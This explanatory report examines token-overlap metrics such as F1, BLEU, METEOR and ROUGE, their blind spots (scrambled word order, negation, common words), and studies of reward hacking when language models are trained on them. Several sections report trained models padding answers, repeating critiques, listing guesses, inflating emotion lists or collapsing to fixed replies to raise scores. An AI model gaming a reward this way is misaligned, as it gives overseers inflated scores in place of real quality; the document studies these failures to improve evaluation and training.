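All 360 distinct orderings of the words in "the cat is on the mat" have an F1 of 1 against that sentence, including "mat the on is cat the". Language models rarely write such gibberish, and are more likely to write a fluent sentence with its nouns swapped, like the earlier example "the mat is on the cat".

BLEU addresses this by matching longer sequences as well as single words. The swapped sentence shares four of its five word pairs with the reference, but only one of its four three-word sequences and none of its three four-word sequences. BLEU usually combines all four lengths with a geometric mean, so the score is 0. This score is too harsh, because many decent translations of a short sentence also share no four-word sequence with the reference. Banerjee and Lavie warn that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless for this reason.

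BLEU can be too lenient about word order in longer sentences. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn cut a translation between any two neighbouring words that don't form a matching pair with the reference. Every longer match lies inside one of the resulting blocks, so shuffling the blocks can't lower the score. A translation with k words and b matching pairs has k − b blocks, which gives (k − b)! orderings. Their example has 18 tokens and 10 matching pairs, so 8! = 40,320 orderings score at least as well as the original. Some translations in a 2005 evaluation had more than 10^73 such orderings. Token-overlap F1 is even more lenient, since it gives the same score to every ordering of the 18 tokens, and there are more than 10^15. The number of orderings for BLEU shrinks as translations get closer to the reference, and an exact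 copy has only one block.

METEOR instead penalizes scattered matches. It groups the matched words into *chunks*, runs of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and computes:

**Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³**

METEOR multiplies its recall-heavy mean by (1 − penalty) to get the final score. "Mat the on is cat the" has six matched words in six chunks, so its penalty is 0.5 and its score is 0.50. This is the maximum penalty, so poor word order can't reduce the mean by more than half. "The mat is on the cat" has four chunks and scores 0.85.

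A harmless change of order can lower the score more than a harmful one. "On the mat is the cat" means the same as the reference, but METEOR gives it 0.50. METEOR chooses the links with the fewest crossings, which here pair each "the" with the wrong partner and break up both "on the mat" and "the cat". Matching word pairs also gives the harmful reordering a higher score, with four matches against three. Neither remedy distinguishes changes of order that alter the meaning from those that don't. In Banerjee and Lavie's tests, adding the penalty raised the correlation with human ratings of individual translations only slightly, from 0.340 to 0.347 for Arabic and from 0.327 to 0.331 for Chinese.

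### Reversed meaning

If the reference is "the treaty was signed in 1848", the candidate "the treaty was not signed in 1848" matches all six reference words and adds one, so its F1 is 12/13, or 0.92. Adding "not" to a copy of a k-word reference always gives 2k/(2k + 1), so the penalty for the error shrinks as texts get longer, and a 30-word reference gives 0.98. METEOR scores the false treaty sentence even higher, at 0.97, because its mean puts little weight on extra words and a single break between chunks barely lowers the score.

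Overlap can therefore rank a false statement above a true one. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared small edits that reverse a statement's meaning with full restatements that preserve it. It measured overlap as the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both texts combined. The reversals averaged about 0.715 and the restatements about 0.062, which correspond to distinct-word F1 scores of roughly 0.83 and 0.12. Real answers would usually show a smaller gap, since a correct answer tends to repeat at least the names and dates.

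Matching by meaning doesn't reliably help. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews studies in which BERTScore and similar metrics gave high scores to sentences paired with their own negations. BERT itself ignored negation when filling in a missing word, but filled it in correctly after extra training on negation. The paper similarly trains evaluation metrics on negation. A metric trained this way may still miss other small edits that make a statement false, such as the one in "The treaty was signed in 1849", which contains no negation and has an F1 of 0.83.

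### Common words

A system can also score well without responding to the input at all. In a 2018 chatbot competition, programs had to chat with a stranger while keeping to a short personal profile. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, report that always replying "i am you to do and your is like" beat every entrant on F1. The reply scored 19.6% on the test set, and the best entrant scored 19.5%. On the validation set the scores were 20.5% and 19.1%. The organisers made the reply by picking several frequent words from the training data.

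The constant string contains nine different words, so one-to-one matching has no repeats to remove. If the human reply is "i am a nurse and i like to cook", the string matches five words and scores 10/18, or 0.56, while the sensible answer "i teach maths at a school" matches two and scores 4/15, or 0.27. The string matches most replies less well. Against an 11-word reply, two matches give it a score of 0.20, which is about its average.

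As with partial matches, adding a word raises the expected F1 when the word's expected match is more than about half the current F1. If F1 is around 0.2, any word with more than about a one-in-ten chance of matching will do this. Adding common words therefore tends to raise low scores, and scores in conversation are low because many different replies are acceptable. Human judges preferred the entry Lost in Conversation, whose F1 was only 17.8%.

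Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, found similar results with real sentences. They searched a training set for the sentence that would get the highest BLEU score if it were the output for every test item. For a set of video captions, that sentence was "A man is playing". It scored 30.6, and the best system scored 47.9. Having many references probably raised the sentence's score, as some videos had up to 41.

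The usual remedy is to give rare words more weight. CIDEr-D does this, and "A man is playing" scored only 0.15 on it, compared with 0.78 for the best system. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) goes further with *Rare F1*, which ignores the most frequent words, up to the point where they account for half of a dataset's text. The constant reply would presumably score close to zero. Rare F1 also separated useful systems more clearly. When a chatbot could look up Wikipedia articles, its Rare F1 rose from 14.8 to 17.8, while its ordinary F1 rose from 21.0 to 22.5.

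But a common word can be essential to the meaning. If Rare F1 drops "not" as too frequent, the false treaty sentence's score rises from 0.92 to 1. When Caglayan and colleagues replaced every "woman" with "man" in a set of human captions, CIDEr-D fell only from 0.896 to 0.889. The drop was small partly because "woman" made up only 0.54% of the words, but a drop that small is easy to overlook, even though every affected caption is wrong.

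### Good answers that score low

The table scores five candidates against "the treaty was signed in 1848". The METEOR column counts only identical words as matches.

| Candidate | F1 | Word-pair F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1848 in signed was treaty the" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| "the treaty was not signed in 1848" | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| "the treaty was signed in 1849" | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
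| "the treaty was signed in 1848 and ratified by both countries later that year" | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| "negotiators concluded the agreement in 1848" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The last two candidates are acceptable, assuming the extra detail is true, but all three scores rank both of them below the negated sentence. F1 penalizes every unmatched word equally, whether it is a surplus copy, an error or a useful detail. A system could raise the longer answer's score from 0.60 to 1 by deleting the eight words about ratification. Optimizing for F1 therefore favors answers that omit anything the reference leaves out.

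In a real example from Bulian and colleagues, a system was asked why Warsaw has so many plant species and explained that the city lies where several large floral regions meet. The answer scored 0.14 because the reference was the single word "location". In another of their examples, a question about two classes of computational problems, the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" scored 0.83 because it shares five of six words with the reference, "NP is not equal to co-NP". In *VākQA* (2026), a set of spoken questions in Telugu, one answer correctly listed the states in a region affected by cyclones but scored 0 because the reference named the region instead.

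These errors matter less when researchers average over many answers to compare whole systems. *CUS-QA* (2025) found that several word- and character-overlap scores correlated above 0.85 with human judgments of systems answering text questions, probably because the answers contained many names. The scores were less reliable for individual answers, which a training reward has to score. Comparisons between systems can also mislead if the systems work differently. In the evaluation that Callison-Burch and colleagues studied, people ranked one entry first out of seven, but BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had edited that entry's output, while the other six entries were fully automatic.

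How well ROUGE-L agrees with human ratings of long answers depends heavily on the type of question. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 2,079 answers from seven language models in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*. For factual questions based on Wikipedia pages, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.56 for ROUGE-L and 0.49 for a GPT-4 judge with detailed criteria. For open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the correlations were −0.08 for ROUGE-L and 0.85 for the judge. ROUGE-L scores also fell as answers got longer.

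*Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) tested F1 on 3,000 wordy answers from five models. Counting an answer as correct when its F1 was above 0.5 matched human verdicts only 28.5% of the time. The cut-off was too strict, since it marked almost every answer wrong. A lower cut-off would only partly help, because F1 alone doesn't separate useful explanations from irrelevant ones.

### Asking whether the answer is equivalent

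An *answer-equivalence model* predicts whether a candidate could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading. The comparison is one-way, so a candidate that improves on the reference can still pass. Bulian and colleagues trained one such model, BEM, on about 9,000 human judgments. Its input includes the question as well as both answers, so it can accept "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers" when the question already mentions teachers. BEM agreed with human raters on 89.7% of test examples, while F1 agreed on 82.9% using the cut-off that worked best on the training data.

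BEM also did well on Balamurali and Cheng's wordy answers, with 82.3% agreement, compared with 83.6% for a judge based on GPT-4o. Their own method reached 84.5% by combining a check for the exact reference text with a model that predicts whether one statement follows from another. However, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally accepts answers that are more specific than the reference, even though the extra detail may be false. Checking whether the reference follows from the answer can also miss false details, because the reference can still follow from an answer that contains them.

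Many evaluations now use a general-purpose language model as a judge, often alongside F1. *MemRR* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, reports both and describes F1 as particularly suitable for concrete answers such as dates, amounts and names. On short items the two can be close. In *ListQA* (2026), where answers are lists of facts, agreement with people was 0.793 for a model judge and 0.735 for a ROUGE cut-off, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

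That correction for chance matters for judges too. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on a standard set of human preferences between pairs of responses. The best judge matched people 85% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.51. Some judges also favoured a response because of its position. Longer responses had almost no advantage, although Xian and colleagues had found that older judges seldom gave long answers low scores. On questions with objectively correct answers, the best judge reached 0.875, so some of the disagreement probably reflects differences in taste.

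LLM judges are less dependable on very long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used outputs averaging more than 9,000 tokens. Qwen3-Max, one of the stronger judges, agreed with experts on 58% of decisions without reference material and 67% with it. References helped most for checking final answers, where they raised GPT-4o-mini from 40% to 80%.

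Language-model judges can also miss a reversal in their own instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and responses the same but reversed the criterion for scoring them. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some failures may come from badly written reversals, since a small language model wrote them, but probably not most, because the researchers checked them by hand.

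## What have models learned when trained on overlap scores?

Models trained on recall have padded their answers, and at least one model trained partly on F1 learned to repeat itself. Other models trained on overlap scores have improved and shown no sign of collapse.

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program gives each one a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

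Suppose a scorer that uses two-sided checking compares four answers with "the cat is on the mat". Three of them are "a dog sat on the mat", and each scores 0.57. The fourth is "a dog sat" followed by "on the mat" five times, and it scores 0.74. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the fourth answer a value of 1.73 and the others −0.58. These values would be the same if the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.17, because the division cancels the size of the gap. A small scoring flaw can therefore have as much influence as a large one when the answers are otherwise equal. The updated model then repeats itself more often, so the next round has more repetition to reinforce. Under one-to-one matching, the fourth answer would score 0.33 against 0.50 for the others, and its value would be −1.73.

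Many training methods also penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this penalty because it held back performance. Without it, a model can also drift further towards outputs that exploit a flaw in the reward.

### Repeated critiques

The clearest case of learned repetition is in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, by a team at Alibaba. Its models compare two chatbot responses, write a critique and choose the better response. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for bad reasons. Even strong models wrote a flawed critique for 20–30% of their correct choices.

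The team therefore added a reward for making the same arguments as a human critique. A separate language model lists the arguments in both critiques and counts the matches. These counts give precision, recall and F1 over arguments instead of words.

Recall doesn't penalise surplus arguments, so a model trained on it learned to write too many critiques, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark results. The team had earlier labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect by hand and checked which measure agreed best with the labels. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and all the human arguments included, recall agreed 94% of the time, F1 86% and precision 80%. The missing penalty did little harm in that test because the writer of the 49 critiques had never been rewarded for recall.

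The team switched to F1 and told the judge to count only the core arguments. The model earned the *process reward* if F1 was above 0.5 and its choice was correct. Only 22% of the training examples had human critiques, so a second model, MetaRM, learned to predict the reward for the rest.

In long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became excessively long. Its process reward rose, but its outcome reward, which depends on choosing the better response, fell.

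This is the repeated-word exploit with arguments in place of tokens. Suppose a human critique makes two arguments, and the model makes one of them plus a wrong one. F1 is 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5, just below the threshold. If the model states its correct argument three times and the judge uses two-sided checking, precision rises to 3/4 while recall stays at 1/2. F1 is then 0.6, enough for the full process reward. One-to-one matching would lower F1 to 0.33.

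To address this, the team had the judge check for repeated arguments first and give a score of 0 if it found any. The published prompt also lets each generated argument match only once, but it counts only *unique* arguments when calculating precision. Without the initial check, a repeated argument would not be penalized, just as a repeated word is not penalized when a scorer compares sets.

A judge that followed those counting rules exactly wouldn't have rewarded repetition either. The judge may have miscounted, or an earlier prompt may have had looser rules. The model could also have been exploiting MetaRM's predictions. The paper describes the problem in one paragraph of an appendix and doesn't count the repeats or compare runs with and without the check. The paper is good evidence that a model can learn this behaviour, but it doesn't show which part of the scoring caused it.

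The final model's critiques were more varied than those of a model rewarded only for correct choices. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633. The process reward also seems to have improved its choices. The seven benchmark scores average 63.4% with the process reward and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the individual scores.)

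### Long lists of emotions

A model can also exploit a scorer that removes duplicates. In *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model can use any words to name the emotions a person shows in a video. The scorer groups related words using *emotion wheels*, diagrams that arrange emotions by similarity, so "joyful" still earns credit when the reference is "happy".

The scorer ignores synonyms within an answer, so adding them doesn't lower the score. Each extra word might also match another emotion in the reference. The model learned to write long lists of emotion words, which were slower to generate and harder to read.

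Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each a factor that multiplies the reward when the model lists more emotions than the reference. In the table, m is the number of emotions the model lists and k is the number in the reference. The middle column shows each penalty when m = 6 and k = 2.

| Penalty | Factor for six emotions against two | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| log k / log m | 0.39 | 68.05 |
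| k / m | 0.33 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (m − k + 1) | 0.20 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, but the strictest one also made the reward deteriorate, so Lian and colleagues prefer the other two. The model trained without a penalty still scores 0.3 to 0.8 points higher on the test than the models trained with one. However, the test uses the same emotion wheels as the reward, so part of that lead may be credit for lucky guesses.

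None of the penalties applies to a list shorter than the reference, so they don't encourage padding the way a brevity penalty does. The logarithmic penalty is otherwise the mildest, but it becomes the harshest when the reference contains a single emotion, because log k is then 0 and any longer list gets no reward.

### Search agents

Models that search for information and then answer questions are often trained on how much their answers overlap with a short reference answer. *MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) tested three rewards for such a model. With the first, token-level recall, the model learned to add irrelevant information to its answers, which became much longer and did worse when a language model judged them.

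The second reward subtracted a penalty for length:

**Reward = recall − 0.2 × log₂(m / 8k), with the penalty kept between 0 and 0.8**

Here m and k are the lengths of the answer and the reference. The answers became much shorter, but the model started listing possible answers instead. The formula helps explain why, since it applies no penalty until the answer is eight times as long as the reference. If the reference is a two-word name, the model can list eight two-word names without penalty. After that, doubling the length adds only 0.2 to the penalty.

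The third reward came from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged whether the answer was consistent with the reference. Training with this reward produced scores 34.71 points higher than training with plain recall and 19.48 points higher than training with the length penalty. This comparison probably favours the third reward, since a Qwen model of the same size also did the final judging. But the gap is large, and the padding and listing were visible in the answers. Wu and colleagues chose the judge as their training reward, although their main results still report token-level recall.

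F1 should discourage both tactics because it includes precision. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with a language model in place of a search engine. They first tried a reward they call exact match, but the agents wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one. Strict exact match would give those answers 0, so the reward was probably *containment*, which checks only whether the reference appears in the answer.

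Sun and colleagues replaced it with token-overlap F1. They don't say how repeated words count towards the overlap, but they evaluated the trained models by strict exact match, which a padded or repetitive answer would fail. The models did better than the comparison methods on seven question-answering datasets, so they can't have been repeating their answers very often.

*R1-Searcher* (2025) compared exact match, containment and F1 as rewards for a seven-billion-parameter model. F1 gave the best final results. Containment led to long responses that padded the correct answer with irrelevant text, while exact match led to shorter responses and worse test performance. Jayadas and colleagues also found F1 a better reward than exact match for a small search agent. These results suggest that partial credit helps and that measuring precision prevents the worst padding.

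However, F1 can still reward a model for listing guesses. Suppose a model assigns one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance, and the two are the same length and share no words. Giving only the first yields an expected F1 of 0.6. Giving both always includes the correct answer, so recall is 1, precision is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. Giving both is the better strategy whenever the model assigns its first choice a probability below two-thirds. One-to-one matching doesn't change this, because neither answer repeats a word. Exact match would score the double answer 0.

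*CoRe* (2026) describes a model that learned this kind of hedging from a different reward. The model rewrites search queries for a video service, and another model scores how well the results fit. That scorer slightly favours shared words, so the rewriter learned to mention several things the user might have meant. The scorer also cut off long queries at a length limit, so any text beyond it did not affect the score. The fix reduced the reward for long queries and added a separate penalty for exceeding the limit.

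### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for overlap rewards. They trained models to follow general instructions, many of them for writing tasks, using BLEU as the reward.

The researchers first checked whether BLEU agrees with human preferences. They had language models write references for 889 prompts, for each of which a person had already chosen between two chatbot responses. With five references, people's preferred response had the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time. Two large *reward models*, which learn to score responses from human preferences, matched people's choices about 77% of the time. Always choosing the longer response would have matched their choices 65.1% of the time. BLEU's agreement depended on the quality of the references, and fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a weak model.

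Chang and colleagues selected 5,000 training prompts from a pool of 50,000, choosing those on which the original model had the lowest BLEU scores. They trained three models with BLEU as the reward and, for comparison, with an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Training with BLEU raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, and training with the reward model raised it to 45.9. Random rewards raised it only to 35.3, so the gain wasn't just a side effect of the training method.

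Two researchers also compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, and both judges were co-authors of the paper, but the results show no sign that the model had learned to produce nonsense that scores well. The BLEU-trained model also did better than the one trained with a reward model on two of three tests of factual accuracy, and about equally well on the third.

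The benefit of BLEU training over supervised training on the references is less clear. With the same number of steps, supervised training scored 45.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly higher than BLEU training's 44.6. Supervised training also scored higher on the smaller Qwen model, and the two were level on Llama.

The results of BLEU training also depended on the choice of prompts. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, random ones gave 40.7, and the easiest gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to train with BLEU on whatever data they have.

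BLEU's clipping may help explain why the models didn't collapse into repetition. Other possible reasons are that BLEU also rewards matching phrases of up to four words, which are harder to match by chance, and that the training was fairly short. Chang and colleagues found that the models still repeated themselves somewhat more than those trained with a reward model. The share of repeated phrases of one to four words was 15.5% with BLEU and 13.2% with the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, 19.5% and 15.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, and 18.9% and 16.0% on Llama.

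Longer texts tend to contain more repeated phrases, and the BLEU-trained Qwen models wrote longer responses. But the BLEU-trained Llama model repeated more even though its responses were shorter. The paper doesn't report repetition before training, so we can't tell whether BLEU increased it or the reward model reduced it. With supervised training, both Qwen models repeated even more, at 20.1% and 22.6%.

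Training can also amplify a habit that the reward doesn't favour. The BLEU-trained version of Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. Chang and colleagues think the training strengthened a slight tendency the model already had. Odd behaviour after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always develop because it raises the score.

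### Overlap rewards on models that already follow instructions

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same university, found much weaker results. It used ROUGE-L and BERTScore as rewards for long answers and compared them with PrefBERT, a small model the researchers had trained on about 19,000 rated answers to predict an answer's quality from the answer and a reference.

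The table shows the main results of both studies. The first three rows are benchmark averages out of 100, and the last two are GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5. The learned reward is a reward model in the first three rows and PrefBERT in the last two.

| Starting model | Before | Overlap reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | BLEU 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | BLEU 33.8 | 36.2 |
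| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | BLEU 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.59 | ROUGE-L 3.37, BERTScore 3.49 | 3.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3.21 | ROUGE-L 2.62, BERTScore 2.47 | 3.74 |

GPT-4 judged that both overlap rewards, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, made the models worse, but human raters scored the overlap-trained models no lower than the original. Four of the researchers rated responses to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names. The original 3B model averaged 3.21, compared with 3.31 for the version trained with ROUGE-L, 3.23 for BERTScore and 3.36 for PrefBERT. PrefBERT still came first, but by much less than in GPT-4's evaluation.

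The models' starting points may explain why the two studies' results differ. Chang and colleagues mostly used models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions well, while Li and colleagues used "Instruct" models, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. The references in Li and colleagues' study included casual answers from Reddit and text from an older language model, and a good model may get worse by imitating these. Even in *BLEUBERI*, the official Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.2, well above the 44.6 that BLEU training achieved. An overlap reward can make a model write more like the references, which helps only if they are better than what the model already writes.

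The choice of metric probably matters less. In a smaller experiment by Chang and colleagues, BERTScore with five references averaged 44.2, close to BLEU's 45.3. BERTScore's greedy alignment could in theory reward repetition, but neither study shows it doing so. In Li and colleagues' tests, 4.69% of word pairs were repeats before BERTScore training and 4.55% were after.

ROUGE-L training nearly doubled that figure to 8.59%, although the responses were slightly shorter than before. Repetition should not have helped the model game the reward, because ROUGE-L compares sequences in order and a surplus copy of a word has nothing to match. If the scorer combined precision with recall, the repeats should have lowered the reward. Supervised training on the same references gave almost as much repetition, at 8.29%, without using any overlap score, so imitating the references may have caused both increases.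 Another possibility, suggested by Li and colleagues, is that the signal was too weak to teach the model anything specific, since ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05 during training.

Models can exploit learned rewards too. Li and colleagues also trained a model using a three-billion-parameter reward model that needs no reference. By step 60, its responses had reached the maximum length. GPT-4 rated the model 3.99, the highest of any trained model, but people rated it only 2.55. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trains a model to write very long texts, reports that its model inserted impressive keywords where they weren't needed. The model also repeated passages with small changes in wording, which are harder to detect than exact copies.

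### A direct test of the matching rule

None of these studies trains the same model with and without a limit on matching identical words. Jin and Gildea's experiment comes closest, but it matches words by similarity. The caption studies change other parts of the score along with the treatment of repeats. The Alibaba study adds a check for repeated arguments but doesn't report a comparison with and without it.

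A direct test would train several copies of one model from the same starting point on the same prompts. One group would train on one-to-one F1 and an equal group on two-sided checking, and the researchers would count repeated phrases throughout training. The task should have fairly long reference answers that the model often gets partly wrong, because two-sided checking rewards repetition only when it dilutes mistakes. A third group would train on a score that compares sets of distinct words, which gives repeats no credit but doesn't penalise them. This would help show whether removing the reward for repetition is enough or whether repeats also need to lower the score.

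## Why does optimising a proxy invite exploitation?

Token-overlap F1 is a *proxy*, a score that people use because the quality they care about is harder to measure. Training on a proxy tends to expose its flaws, for reasons that take three steps to explain:

1. The proxy agrees with quality on the texts that people used to test it.
2. Optimisation produces texts unlike those.
3. Where the proxy and quality disagree, optimisation favours texts that score high for the wrong reason.

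Repeated words fit this pattern if the scorer uses two-sided checking. On texts without padding, that rule works about as well as one-to-one matching, so a test on ordinary answers probably wouldn't reveal the flaw. For example, both rules score "a cat sat on the mat" about 0.17 higher than "a dog sat on the mat". Training then samples many answers, a few of which repeat words in a loop, and reinforces those answers because they score higher.

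This is a tendency, not a certainty. If the model never produces a loop, training has nothing to reinforce.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point about monetary policy, where he noticed that statistical relationships seemed to break down most severely for the measures policymakers had chosen as targets. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, he said that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a recollection reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line and recommends *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) as the source.

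In this case, the regularity is that better answers tend to share more words with the reference, and the pressure comes from training. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which such a regularity can fail:

- *Regressional*: picking the highest score also picks for luck. The best-scoring of 100 ordinary translations probably owes part of its lead to a chance agreement with the reference's wording.
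- *Extremal*: the regularity holds for ordinary cases but not for the unusual ones that optimisation reaches.
- *Causal*: raising the proxy directly doesn't raise quality, because the proxy was never what caused it.
- *Adversarial*: someone with a different goal takes advantage of the measure.

When a trained model exploits the metric by repeating words, the failure is mainly extremal. Heavily repetitive texts are too rare in ordinary data to affect the correlation between overlap and quality, but training can make them common. The failure is also partly causal. A good answer shares words with the reference because their content is similar, and adding another "mat" raises the overlap without adding content. When a person pads a text on purpose, the failure is adversarial.

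### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A *policy* is a rule for choosing outputs, such as a language model that assigns a probability to each possible answer. Let J₁ be a policy's average score on the proxy and J₂ its average quality. The proxy is *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

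**J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)**

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers quality. Two-sided checking is hackable because π could always write the dog sentence and π′ could add four more copies of "on the mat". One-to-one F1 ranks that pair correctly, but it is also hackable because it scores "the treaty was not signed in 1848" higher than a true and more detailed answer.

Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every policy that chooses its outputs at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as quality does, unless one of the two scores is constant. A proxy can therefore rank individual texts correctly and still be hackable. Suppose texts A, B and C have quality 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. A policy that writes A 65% of the time and C otherwise averages 0.65 on both.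 Switching to a policy that always writes B raises the proxy to 0.8 but lowers quality to 0.5.

If the set of policies is finite and the policies don't all behave identically, useful unhackable proxies always exist. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

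Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because one badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never come across it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. It requires the proxy to correlate with quality on the outputs of a *base policy*, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if a policy with the highest possible proxy score can have lower quality than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journeys until the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

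Both ways of counting words are also hackable by this definition. Under two-sided checking, an exact copy of the reference scores 1, and so does a copy followed by a hundred repeats of "on the mat". One-to-one matching penalises the repeats but still gives a perfect score to the scrambled sentence "mat the on is cat the", which is worse than what most models write before they are trained on the score.

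### Do learned scorers escape the problem?

A neural network trained on human ratings can take grammar and meaning into account, but it may still fail to recognise padding. It learns only from the texts that people rated, and those may include hardly any padding.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained a German-to-English translation model with a small version of BLEURT as the reward. The model's BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of very long sentences became more repetitive as training went on. Of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 had more than 40% repeated three-token phrases. Among translations of very long sentences, those above 40% repetition averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, and those below 20% averaged 42.3. The gap of 0.4 is too small to show that BLEURT rewarded repetition, but BLEURT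 clearly didn't penalise it, and the lack of a penalty may have been enough to let repetition increase.

A scorer can also be highly accurate and still fail as a reward. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether a completed Sudoku grid was valid. Among its million training examples, they labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data but accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7. A generator trained with its verdicts as the reward soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the examples labelled valid produced 74.7% valid grids.

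In another version, nearly every invalid training grid had repeats in its last nine numbers, so the classifier could treat the absence of repeats as a sign of validity. The generator learned to avoid those repeats, but early in training 92.8% of its answers without them were still wrong. A penalty for repetition is also a proxy, and a model can avoid the penalty without getting better at the task.

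In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to search for exploitable flaws in learned scorers. They trained a chatbot on each of several scorers, ran each experiment ten times and examined the highest-scoring run. Many of the chatbots gave one fixed reply to everything. The one trained on a scorer called MAUDE, using a dataset of everyday conversations, always replied "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?"

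The table gives average scores on that dataset. The last column gives the scores for replies that just copy the conversation so far.

| Scorer | Human replies | Fixed reply | Copied conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.985 | 0.921 |
| USR MLM | 0.409 | 0.505 | 0.811 |
| BlenderLM | 0.183 | 0.239 | 0.233 |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.435 | 0.0002 |

The fixed reply beat human replies on all four scorers. For ATT, it was a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and repeated words. The experiment looked for the worst case, so it shows that these flaws exist but not how often ordinary training would find them.

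More recently, researchers have found repetition without looking for it. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics with *process rewards*, which score each step of its reasoning. With two earlier reward models, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The share of repeated two- or three-word phrases came close to its maximum of 1, and one answer repeated "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over. This probably happened because each harmless extra step added to the total reward.

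The team's own reward is the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct, given that all earlier steps were. This is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total. The model trained on it stayed stable and reached 77.8% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% for the other two. However, when the team applied a logarithm to the older rewards, the answers became drastically shorter, so removing the incentive to pad can create an incentive to stop early.

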